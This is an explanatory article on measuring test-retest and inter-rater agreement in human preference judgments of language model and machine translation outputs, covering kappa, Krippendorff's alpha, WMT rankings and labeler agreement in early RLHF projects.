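# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of human preference judgments on language model outputs

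## What preference judgments are and how agreement is measured

A preference judgment is a person's statement of which of two language model responses is better, or a score that the person gives to a single response. Developers depend on these judgments because most requests to a model, called prompts, have no answer key. For example, there is no single correct birthday poem or explanation of a tax rule. A rater is anyone who gives a preference judgment, such as a hired labeler, an expert or an ordinary chatbot user.

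Researchers measure the consistency of preference judgments in two ways. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same judgment on the same item. Test-retest agreement, sometimes called intra-rater or intra-annotator agreement, is how often one rater gives the same judgment on the same item on two occasions.

### One pair of responses, four forms of judgment

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two answers from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended exchanges between people and chatbots. Both answer a question about linear graphs (in mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines). Response 1 is long, with headings, formal notation and a list of applications. It describes a linear graph as a row of points in which every point is joined to two neighbors, except the two at the ends, which are joined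 to one. Response 2 is much shorter. It draws five points in a row, lettered A to E, and defines a linear graph as one in which every point is joined to exactly two others. Researchers can ask a rater to judge this pair in several ways (the answers in the last column are invented).

| Form | Options | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Response 1; Response 2 | Response 2 |
| Choice with ties | Response 1; tie; Response 2 | Tie |
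| Strength of preference | 1 much better; 1 better; tie; 2 better; 2 much better | 2 better |
| Score for one response | 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) | Response 2 gets a 4 |

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives practical examples of these forms. Some early work on training chatbots used an eight-step scale, which rules out ties because an even number of steps has no midpoint. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where users vote between two models' answers, offers a tie option. A thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer is a score with two values. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes two finer ways to record the strength of a preference. Wilde and colleagues gave users a slider from −1 to 1, and Papadimitriou and Brown had users sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how large one gap between tiers was relative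 to another.

The form of the judgment affects how much agreement a study can find. A rater with no opinion about the two graph answers can choose a tie if the form allows one. Under forced choice, the same rater must pick an answer and may well pick the other one next week. Whether a study counts ties also changes the agreement rate it reports, as the results from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena show.

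Developers use many preference judgments to train language models. They fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual link between scores and choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, it gives the probability that a rater prefers the first as 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If raters pick one response three times in four, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.1, and if they split evenly it is zero, so disagreement among raters directly affects the scores. According to both *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) and Lambert, developers often reduce graded answers to one chosen and one rejected response before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Public leaderboards also use preference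 judgments, in the form of users' votes, to rank whole models. Human judgments are also the standard for checking LLM judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better response in place of a person. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* treats such a judge as one more rater and recommends calibrating it against human judgments. In all of these uses, inconsistent ratings impose a noise ceiling, a limit on how well even a perfect predictor could match them.

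### Two raters, or one rater twice

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, draw a distinction about doctors reading test results that also applies to preference judgments. Only the time differs when one observer reassesses the same patients under identical conditions, whereas different observers assessing the same patients each bring their own rating style.

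Suppose that on a given pair one rater picks Response 1 with probability p and another picks it with probability q, with every choice independent. The two raters agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The first repeats their own choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaged over the two raters, test-retest agreement exceeds inter-rater agreement by (p − q)². If both raters pick Response 1 with probability 0.7, both rates are 58%. If one picks it with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, test-retest agreement is 82% and inter-rater agreement is 18%.

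High test-retest agreement with low inter-rater agreement therefore points to stable differences of opinion, such as when one rater always prefers the short answer and another the thorough one. Low test-retest agreement with high inter-rater agreement cannot arise under these assumptions. It requires something that changes everyone's judgments between the two occasions, such as a public event or a change of instructions. Memory can raise test-retest agreement, since a rater who recalls their first judgment may repeat it.

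In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) use a two-by-two matrix to compare how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. Where both rates are low, they suspect an ambiguous or difficult task, or careless work. They tried the matrix out on 16 crowdworkers, who labeled the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks, which included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, were not preference judgments, and earlier raters had disagreed about the items. The crowdworkers matched each other 66.7% of the time and themselves 74.2% of the time. To test the matrix, two trained researchers labeled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels did not explain the agreement rates, and the two often disagreed about the labels.

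Qiu and colleagues found a wider gap when eight raters scored how similar two responses were in meaning, on a five-point scale. When 24 items were repeated with the responses in reverse order, each repeat score fell within one point of the original. Scores from two raters were that close in 81.5% of comparisons. But the number of repeats was small, and some came as few as a dozen items after the original, so the rater may have remembered it.

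Papers rarely report test-retest agreement. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that did, and most of those that made the interval clear had repeated the items within a single session. Without a test-retest figure, low inter-rater agreement is hard to interpret, because the raters may hold different but stable views or may each be partly guessing.

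### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of paired judgments that match. Take two raters who each make a forced choice on the same 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Second rater: Response 1 | Second rater: Response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: Response 1 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First rater: Response 2 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

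They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so percent agreement is 75%. Some of that would occur even if neither had read a word. The first rater picks Response 1 in 60% of pairs and the second in 55%. Two people who chose at random at those rates would both pick Response 1 in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both pick Response 2 in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, which makes 51% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

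kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These raters differ on 25% of pairs, about half the 49% expected by chance.

Chance agreement has more than one definition. If each rater is treated as tossing a fair coin, chance agreement is 50% and the coefficient is twice the observed agreement minus one, here 0.50. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' rates for both raters (57.5% for Response 1), which gives 0.49.

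In pairwise comparisons, kappa depends on how the responses are labeled, even though the names "Response 1" and "Response 2" are arbitrary. Suppose each of the 100 pairs sets a new model against an old one, and the researchers record every choice by model instead of by position. The raters still agree on 75 pairs. But if they both chose the new model in 70 of these and the old model in 5, and the 25 disagreements split 13 to 12, then one rater chose the new model 83% of the time and the other 82%. Chance agreement rises to 71%, and kappa drops to 0.13, although no judgment has changed. Readers therefore need to know what the labels stood for to interpret a kappa for pairwise comparisons.

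### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters and treats all disagreements as equally serious. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the coefficients that relax these limits. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters if every item has the same number of them. For each item, researchers compute the share of rater pairs that agree. They average these shares across items and correct for the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from the pooled choices. If three raters split two to one, two thirds of them are in the majority, but agreement on that item is one third because only one of the three pairs agrees.

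Measures of agreement on graded judgments should give partial credit for near agreement. A rater who finds Response 2 better disagrees slightly with one who finds it much better, and strongly with one who finds Response 1 much better. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by its distance on the scale. On the five-step scale above, linear weights penalize a disagreement between the two extremes four times as much as one between neighboring steps, and quadratic weights penalize it sixteen times as much.

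Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two judgments. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgments, so it suits projects where each rater sees only some of the items. When two raters judge every item with unordered labels, alpha uses the pooled chance rate of Scott's pi with a correction for small samples, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, which is not strictly correct, though all three coefficients round to 0.49 in the table above.

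The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random error. One version applies to a single rater and another to the average of several, and their values can be very different. If the single-rater value is 0.40, the value for the average of five raters is (5 × 0.40) / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77. A study that reports only the value for the average has not shown that individual raters agree. An ordinary correlation can also mislead, because two raters' scores correlate perfectly when one rater always scores one point below the other, even though they never give the same score.

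### Lopsided labels and verbal bands

When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can be low even if raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a test of whether chatbots apply remembered user preferences in the right situations. Two raters independently checked 400 situations written for the test; they were not comparing responses. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One rater accepted 397 situations and the other 394. They never rejected the same situation, so they agreed on 391 of 400, or 97.75%. Chance agreement is (0.9925 × 0.985) + (0.0075 × 0.015), or 97.77%, so kappa is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance.

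The same raters also judged whether the remembered preference applied in each situation. They agreed on 99.25% of the situations, hardly more than before, and kappa was 0.985. Each answer fit about half of the situations, so chance agreement was near 50%.

The negative value carries some information, because two raters who never rejected the same request have given no sign that they can recognize a bad one. But a handful of rejections determines the whole coefficient, which doesn't show that both raters found nearly all the requests acceptable. Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable under skewed labels, defines chance agreement differently and comes to 0.98 on the same counts. Reporting agreement separately for each label, which Vanbelle and colleagues call specific agreement, is more informative. For these two raters, it is 98.9% on acceptances and zero on rejections.

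Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". These bands are a convention, and *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of questionnaires for child-care centers, reports that Landis and Koch themselves called them arbitrary. Fleiss proposed different bands, in which 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good".

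Equally accurate raters can also fall into different bands depending on the number of labels. Two raters who each find the right label 85% of the time, and otherwise err at random, reach a kappa of 0.49 ("moderate") with two equally common labels and 0.66 ("substantial") with five. Sampling error makes the band more uncertain. With only 100 pairs, the kappa of 0.49 in the worked table has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.66, which spans "fair" to "substantial".

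### Raters who agree and are wrong

These statistics measure reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the measurement captures what researchers intend, in this case the quality of a response. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that raters can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way. They add that agreement may not mean much when the task is to state a preference. Two people with different tastes can disagree while each reports their own taste correctly.

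Raters can score a false answer above a correct one, as happened with the two answers about linear graphs. Response 1 defines the term correctly, but the definition in Response 2 is false. If every point in a connected figure touches exactly two others, the points form a closed loop, and in the response's own drawing the end points A and E each touch only one. The 25 people who rated the pair for Infinity-Chat gave Response 2 a mean score of 3.92 out of 5 and Response 1 a mean of 3.20. Their scores also varied less for Response 2, with a standard deviation of 0.74 against 1.26 for Response 1. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 preferred Response 2, and some may have noticed the mistake and liked the brevity anyway. As evidence of which answer is correct, however, the scores favor the wrong one, and adding more raters of the same kind would make the means more precise without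 correcting that error.

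## Machine translation rankings, where both kinds of agreement were measured

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) began in 2006 as a yearly competition in which research groups enter translation systems and people judge the output. Its organizers showed raters some items twice so they could measure test-retest agreement as well as inter-rater agreement. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that they already did this in 2007, but the 2010 edition has the most useful reanalysis. The systems of 2010 were far weaker than today's language models, but the rating task was much the same as it is for language models today. Raters read several responses to one input and decided which were better.

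In 2010, raters saw a source sentence, a human reference translation, and translations by five systems. They ranked the five system translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons, each with three possible outcomes (first better, tie, second better).

Raters, most of them members of the competing teams or volunteers, worked in batches of 20 screens with three sentences on each. Two of the 20 screens repeated earlier comparisons from the same batch, with the same systems. Another nine used sentences from a pool of only 60 per language pair, so that different raters would often judge the same material. The organizers also included the human reference translation among the systems to identify raters who clicked at random, since they would fail to rank it highly.

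### Agreement across eight language pairs

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, recomputed agreement from the published rankings. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were:

| Translation | Test-retest kappa | Inter-rater kappa |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.607 | 0.492 |
| English to German | 0.560 | 0.512 |
| Spanish to English | 0.693 | 0.508 |
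| English to Spanish | 0.696 | 0.594 |
| French to English | 0.722 | 0.452 |
| English to French | 0.636 | 0.449 |
| Czech to English | 0.700 | 0.504 |
| English to Czech | 0.620 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.654 | 0.494 |

Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every row, but the gap varied widely. It was 0.27 for French to English, which suggests that raters held fairly stable views that differed from person to person. It was only 0.05 for English to German, so those raters were nearly as inconsistent with themselves as with each other.

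All of these figures include comparisons with the human reference, which make agreement look higher than it was for comparisons between two systems. The reference won or tied about 96% of its comparisons, and raters could easily agree on that. When Bojar and colleagues pooled all language pairs and left the reference out, test-retest kappa fell from 0.633 to 0.601 and inter-rater kappa from 0.487 to 0.439. The lower figures better reflect how consistently people choose between two machine outputs.

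Agreement also fell as sentences got longer. Without the reference, Bojar and colleagues considered inter-rater agreement reasonably high only for sentences of up to about 10 words, and the median sentence had 20. They recommended showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences. Most chatbot answers are much longer than 20 words, though longer answers may also give raters more differences to judge by.

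### Why one third is the wrong chance rate

The organizers assumed that the three outcomes of a comparison were equally likely, so two raters choosing at random would agree 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 of the time. Bojar and colleagues objected that even random clicking on the WMT screen would not make the outcomes equally likely. Raters give each translation one of five ranks, and only five of the 25 possible combinations for two translations are ties. With random clicking, a tie therefore has probability 1/5 and each of the other outcomes 2/5, so chance agreement is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36.

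They preferred to estimate chance agreement from raters' actual answers, as Scott's pi does. Raters declared a tie in 16.8% of comparisons, which puts chance agreement at 0.374. Without the reference, test-retest agreement becomes 0.575 and inter-rater agreement 0.403. The change is small here, but it matters more when researchers compare individual raters, because someone who calls most pairs a tie will often match their own earlier answers even without looking closely at either translation.

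### How much disagreement comes from one person

Percent agreement avoids the dispute about chance. To recover it from the organizers' kappas, multiply by two thirds and add one third:

test-retest agreement = 0.601 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 73.4%

inter-rater agreement = 0.439 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 62.6%

Raters therefore disagreed with themselves on 26.6% of comparisons and with each other on 37.4%. About 71% of the disagreement between two people would have arisen if one person had judged twice. The other 29%, or 10.8 percentage points, comes from differences between people.

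This split extends the earlier model of two raters choosing independently to three possible answers, which one rater gives with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the other with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The first rater disagrees with themselves with probability 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²), and the two disagree with each other with probability 1 − (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃). It follows that

disagreement between the two = their average disagreement with themselves + ½[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²]

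The first term is the within-person part and the second is the between-person part.

The choice of chance rate does not affect the proportions. Disagreement equals (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement), so dividing one disagreement rate by the other cancels the chance term. The Scott's pi figures give the same result, 0.425 / 0.597 = 0.71.

Two assumptions matter more. The first is that the comparisons raters saw twice were as hard as those shared between different raters, and were judged by a similar mix of raters. WMT's sampling made this plausible but did not guarantee it. Seven tenths is too low if the repeated comparisons were easier, and too high if they were harder.

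Second, the two occasions must be independent. In 2010 the deliberate repeats fell within one batch of 20 screens, so raters may have remembered their earlier rankings, which would make the within-person part look too small. If raters recalled their first answer on one repeat in five, they would have disagreed with themselves on 26.6 / 0.8 = 33% of the remaining repeats, and the within-person share would be 89% instead of 71%. If they recalled it on 29% of repeats, the between-person part would fall to zero. A longer interval reduces this problem, as in a 2026 study that asked chatbot users to choose again after three days.

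Bojar and colleagues give an example of inconsistency that no difference in quality can explain. Two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. One rater ranked the two translations second and fifth, and on another occasion fifth and fourth.

Other disagreements had an identifiable cause. One English source sentence said the company FCC "awarded" a tunnel contract, while the Czech reference said FCC had received it. Two systems followed the English. Six people compared their translations. Three accepted both because they matched the source, and the other three rejected both because they contradicted the reference. The two groups would probably have split the same way a week later, since they were applying different standards.

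Six people compared two systems' translations of 63 sentences from the English-to-Czech task, choosing one translation, the other, "both fine" or "both wrong". Two of the six were the main developers of the competing systems, and they judged blind. They agreed on 35 sentences (56%), and each slightly favored his own system. In 15 of their 28 disagreements, one picked a winner where the other rejected both translations, so they differed more in strictness than in which system they preferred. All six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. Nobody repeated the exercise, so its results cannot show how stable these differences were.

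### Other rankings with repeated items

The within-person share was also large in other WMT rankings. In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that raters matched themselves on 74.9% of comparisons and each other on 58.2%. In 2010, the organizers separately tried crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who matched themselves on only 53.8% of comparisons and each other on 44.1% (Koehn, 2010, *WMT10 Shared Tasks*). The rate assumed for guessing was one third. The 2016 figures below are averages over language pairs.

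| Rankings | Test-retest kappa | Inter-rater kappa | Within-person share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.623 | 0.373 | 60% |
| 2010, main raters, no reference | 0.601 | 0.439 | 71% |
| 2010, crowdworkers, no reference | 0.307 | 0.161 | 83% |
| 2016 | 0.529 | 0.357 | 73% |

The crowdworkers' share is the highest because many of their answers were close to guesses. People who are guessing agree with each other about as often as they agree with their own earlier answers.

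Better-trained raters may be more consistent. Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, had translation students redo the 2013 English-to-German ranking, with 10% of the items repeated. They report a kappa of 0.772 for the same student and 0.510 for different students, both higher than the figures they give for the researchers who judged in 2013. Taken at face value, these figures imply that just under half of the students' disagreement came from students contradicting their own earlier judgments. However, the pilot for this study lists chance rates as low as 0.095, although the stated formula cannot give less than one third for three outcomes. Chance rates that are too low inflate kappa. The pilot's raw agreement percentages avoid this problem, and students still matched their own earlier judgments on about 80% of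 comparisons on average.

### From rankings to scores and marked errors

In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended ranking translations over scoring them. Raters who scored fluency from 1 to 5 reached an inter-rater kappa of only 0.250, compared with 0.373 for ranking sentences, and they took longer. But Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out that agreement on rankings was low even when the same rater saw the same pair twice. WMT later returned to scoring translations individually, which became its official method in 2017, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, mention that a very sensitive slider could by itself make one person's scores vary.

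More recent evaluations ask professional translators to mark each error and its severity, and compute a score from the marks. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether it helps to show two translations side by side. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways, and the researchers converted every result to "better", "tie" or "worse". Krippendorff's alpha was:

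| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two, no marking | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Marking errors in two translations side by side improved agreement most, at least for English to German. Asking only which translation was better improved agreement little, though it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who don't mark errors must weigh accuracy and style in their heads. In both side-by-side methods, agreement was highest on the shortest segments, which fits the 2010 pattern.

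Song and colleagues also measured how consistently each rater marked an error that appeared in two translations. Raters who worked on one translation at a time marked the error the same way in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. With the translations side by side, the rates rose to 68% and 79%. Marking errors consistently this way is easier than repeating a judgment later, because the rater can see both translations at once. But consistency also improved between translations that had not appeared together, which suggests that raters had settled on steadier standards.

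In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked translators to revise existing error marks without telling them who had made the marks. Translators left 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of another person's. When revising their own annotations, they also added new marks equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Much of their inconsistency therefore came from errors they had missed the first time.

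These rates are not test-retest agreement, because the translators could see the earlier marks and may have deferred to them. To check for this, the researchers planted false errors, and translators left 13% to 25% of them unchanged. Revision somewhat raised agreement between raters on how two translations compared. After one rater had revised their own marks, agreement with another rater's first attempt rose from 52.6% to 53.4% for Chinese to English, and from 57.2% to 59.0% for English to German. When a third person had also revised the other rater's marks, agreement rose to 57.3% and 64.6%.

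### Whether researchers still collect repeats

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with hidden duplicates, in which professionals marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored them from 0 to 100. Under the existing WMT method, two scores for the same translation differed by 5.9 points on average when they came from one person and by 15.9 when they came from two. In a larger trial of a new method, the average differences were 8.4 to 14.1 points for one person and 17.0 to 20.0 for two, depending on how many translations appeared together.

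Showing three translations at once, which the researchers recommend, gave the smallest gap between people. Individuals were not more consistent, with a same-person gap of 10.5 points, compared with 9.7 for one translation at a time. The same-person figures are probably too low, because the duplicates belonged to the same document and raters could go back and change earlier answers.

It is less clear whether WMT's yearly campaign still collects repeat judgments from the same rater. WMT (2026) planned to use the new side-by-side method for its 2026 evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyzes the resulting data, reports more than one set of marks for 19.2% of the combinations of text segment and system, but does not state whether the same person supplied them. If different people did, the repeats measure only inter-rater agreement. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026)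 found a 59% overlap in the errors marked by different annotators. This figure has the same limit, since it cannot by itself separate differences of opinion from errors that an annotator happened to miss.

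## Labelers hired to train the first instruction-following assistants

Papers on language models still quote agreement rates from a few projects that ran between 2019 and 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic hired people to compare model outputs, trained reward models on their answers, and checked how often people agreed. These rates all measure inter-rater agreement, but the projects compared different groups of people on different tasks and treated ties differently, so two similar figures can mean different things.

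### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, with no option to declare a tie, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

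Five labelers each answered 5% of the questions, and two researchers later answered 100 of these. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on both cheerful continuations and Reddit summaries.

The paper gives conflicting figures for agreement between researchers and labelers. The main text gives 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats those figures. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between two labelers. The table is probably right, because it lists every pairing with its margin of error. In both versions, agreement involving labelers was much closer to chance than agreement between researchers.

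This mismatch affected the trained model. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, although it copied 71% of its sentences whole from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying.

Even careful raters sometimes disagreed. When all four summaries have flaws, a rater must decide which flaw matters most, and Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to do this consistently themselves. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem instead, since two people who name different problems may still accept each other's answers.

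### Closer contact with labelers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries and worked much more closely with the labelers. New labelers practiced on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The researchers then answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, showed labelers their disagreements, and dismissed the weakest performers.

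Labelers now compared two summaries and used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one was better. To calculate agreement, the researchers ignored the degree of confidence and dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent, so chance agreement was 50%.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points, one standard error), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). The difference is small enough to be sampling error. Both figures come from the type of comparison researchers had labeled most often, between two summaries by the same small model. Across the full training data, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

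The researchers agreed with each other about as well in 2020 as in 2019. They agreed on 61% of four-way choices between Reddit summaries in 2019 and 73% of two-way choices in 2020, or 0.48 and 0.46 after correcting for chance. The labelers' chance-corrected agreement changed much more, rising from 0.28 to 0.44 with each other and from 0.17 to 0.46 with researchers, based on the 2019 appendix table and the full 2020 training data. The comparison is rough because picking the best of four is a different task from picking the better of two, but it suggests that closer contact mainly moved labelers toward the researchers' judgments.

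On comparisons that several people had labeled, one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all the comparisons had been equally hard and each labeler had independently agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labelers often disagreed with the researchers on the same comparisons, or that some comparisons were hard for everyone.

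The team usually collected only one judgment per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. It also found that removing the labelers who agreed least with the others did not make the reward model more accurate.

### From summaries to open-ended requests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request, and most requests came from OpenAI's customers. Each ranking yielded many pairwise comparisons. The ranking screen encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The researchers dropped ties when they trained the reward model, but they report agreement rates without mentioning ties.

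The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, hired to test whether the results held for other people, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, although only the first group had passed a screening test.

That does not show that screening lowers agreement. Three of the test's four parts concerned sensitive content, and only one compared candidates' rankings with the researchers' own. The two groups may also have judged different material. The second group produced no training data, so its comparisons probably came from tests of one model against another, where the better response may be easier to see.

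Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, assuming that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They did not filter crowdworkers by agreement, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for the lighter checking. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers excluded the weakest preferences from the data.

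The researchers later judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 58% to 68%). They called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. A reward model can score above 63% on such data because it learns from many people's choices.

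### Why one project reports 63% and another 77%

The last column below corrects for chance agreement of 25% on four-way choices and 50% on two-way choices. The 2019 figures come from the appendix table.

| Source | People compared | Ties | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Two researchers | Not offered | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| | Researcher and labeler | Not offered | 38–44% | 0.17–0.25 |
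| | Two labelers | Not offered | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two summaries | Two researchers | Dropped | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researcher and labeler | Dropped | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two labelers | Dropped | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, ranked responses | Two training labelers | Allowed; treatment not stated | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out labelers | Allowed; treatment not stated | 77.3% | 0.55 |
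| Bai and colleagues, two replies | Researcher and crowdworker | Weakest preferences left out | 63% | 0.26 |

The difference between 63% and 77% is large, since chance-corrected agreement roughly doubles. Much of it could come from how similar the two responses were. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, but about 80% of the time when one was by a person and the other by a less trained model. That gap is as wide as the one between 63% and 77%, even though the raters and instructions were the same. Anthropic's crowdworkers also sometimes compared two replies from the same model.

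Labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, and about 85% of the time when the most proficient labelers judged the easiest. Because both skill and difficulty varied, these figures don't show how much skill mattered.

The labelers' instructions also differed. OpenAI gave its summary labelers a list of criteria in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary represented the post well. Anthropic's crowdworkers relied mostly on their own intuitions. Anthropic's researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links. A researcher who tried the links would probably have chosen differently.

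Feedback probably helped too, given how much more the labelers agreed with the researchers in 2020 than in 2019. But the 2020 project also changed the form of the judgment and how it collected data. Because several things changed at once between projects, the published rates cannot show how much each contributed. A later study of Anthropic's data makes the effect of dropping ties easier to estimate.

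### Scores and choices on the same responses

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The students had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately did not define "quality".

Two students judged each comparison, and each student used two formats at different times. In one format, they scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose one or neither. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by checking which response had the higher score.

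| Outcome for the two students | Separate scores | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% |
| Only one had no preference | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Students answered "no preference" in 20% of direct choices, and in 22% of comparisons only one of the two students did, so both did in about 9%. The 59% agreement rate includes these shared ties. The students picked the same response in about 50% of comparisons and opposite responses in 19%. Dropping every comparison with a "no preference" answer, as the 2020 project did, would have raised agreement to 50 / (50 + 19), or about 72%.

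The students agreed with each other 72% of the time, which equals the rate for trained labelers in 2020 and is well above the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The students had little training and vague instructions. However, they were compared with each other, not with the original crowdworkers, who had held the conversations themselves.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct choices were more reliable than separate scores. Direct choices produced more exact matches, but also more opposite preferences. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for pairwise comparisons in expert judgments of aesthetic quality. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with separate scores. The experts used the scoring scale very differently, with one giving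 the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. Aesthetic judgments may not be a good guide to judgments of chatbot answers, where correctness also matters.

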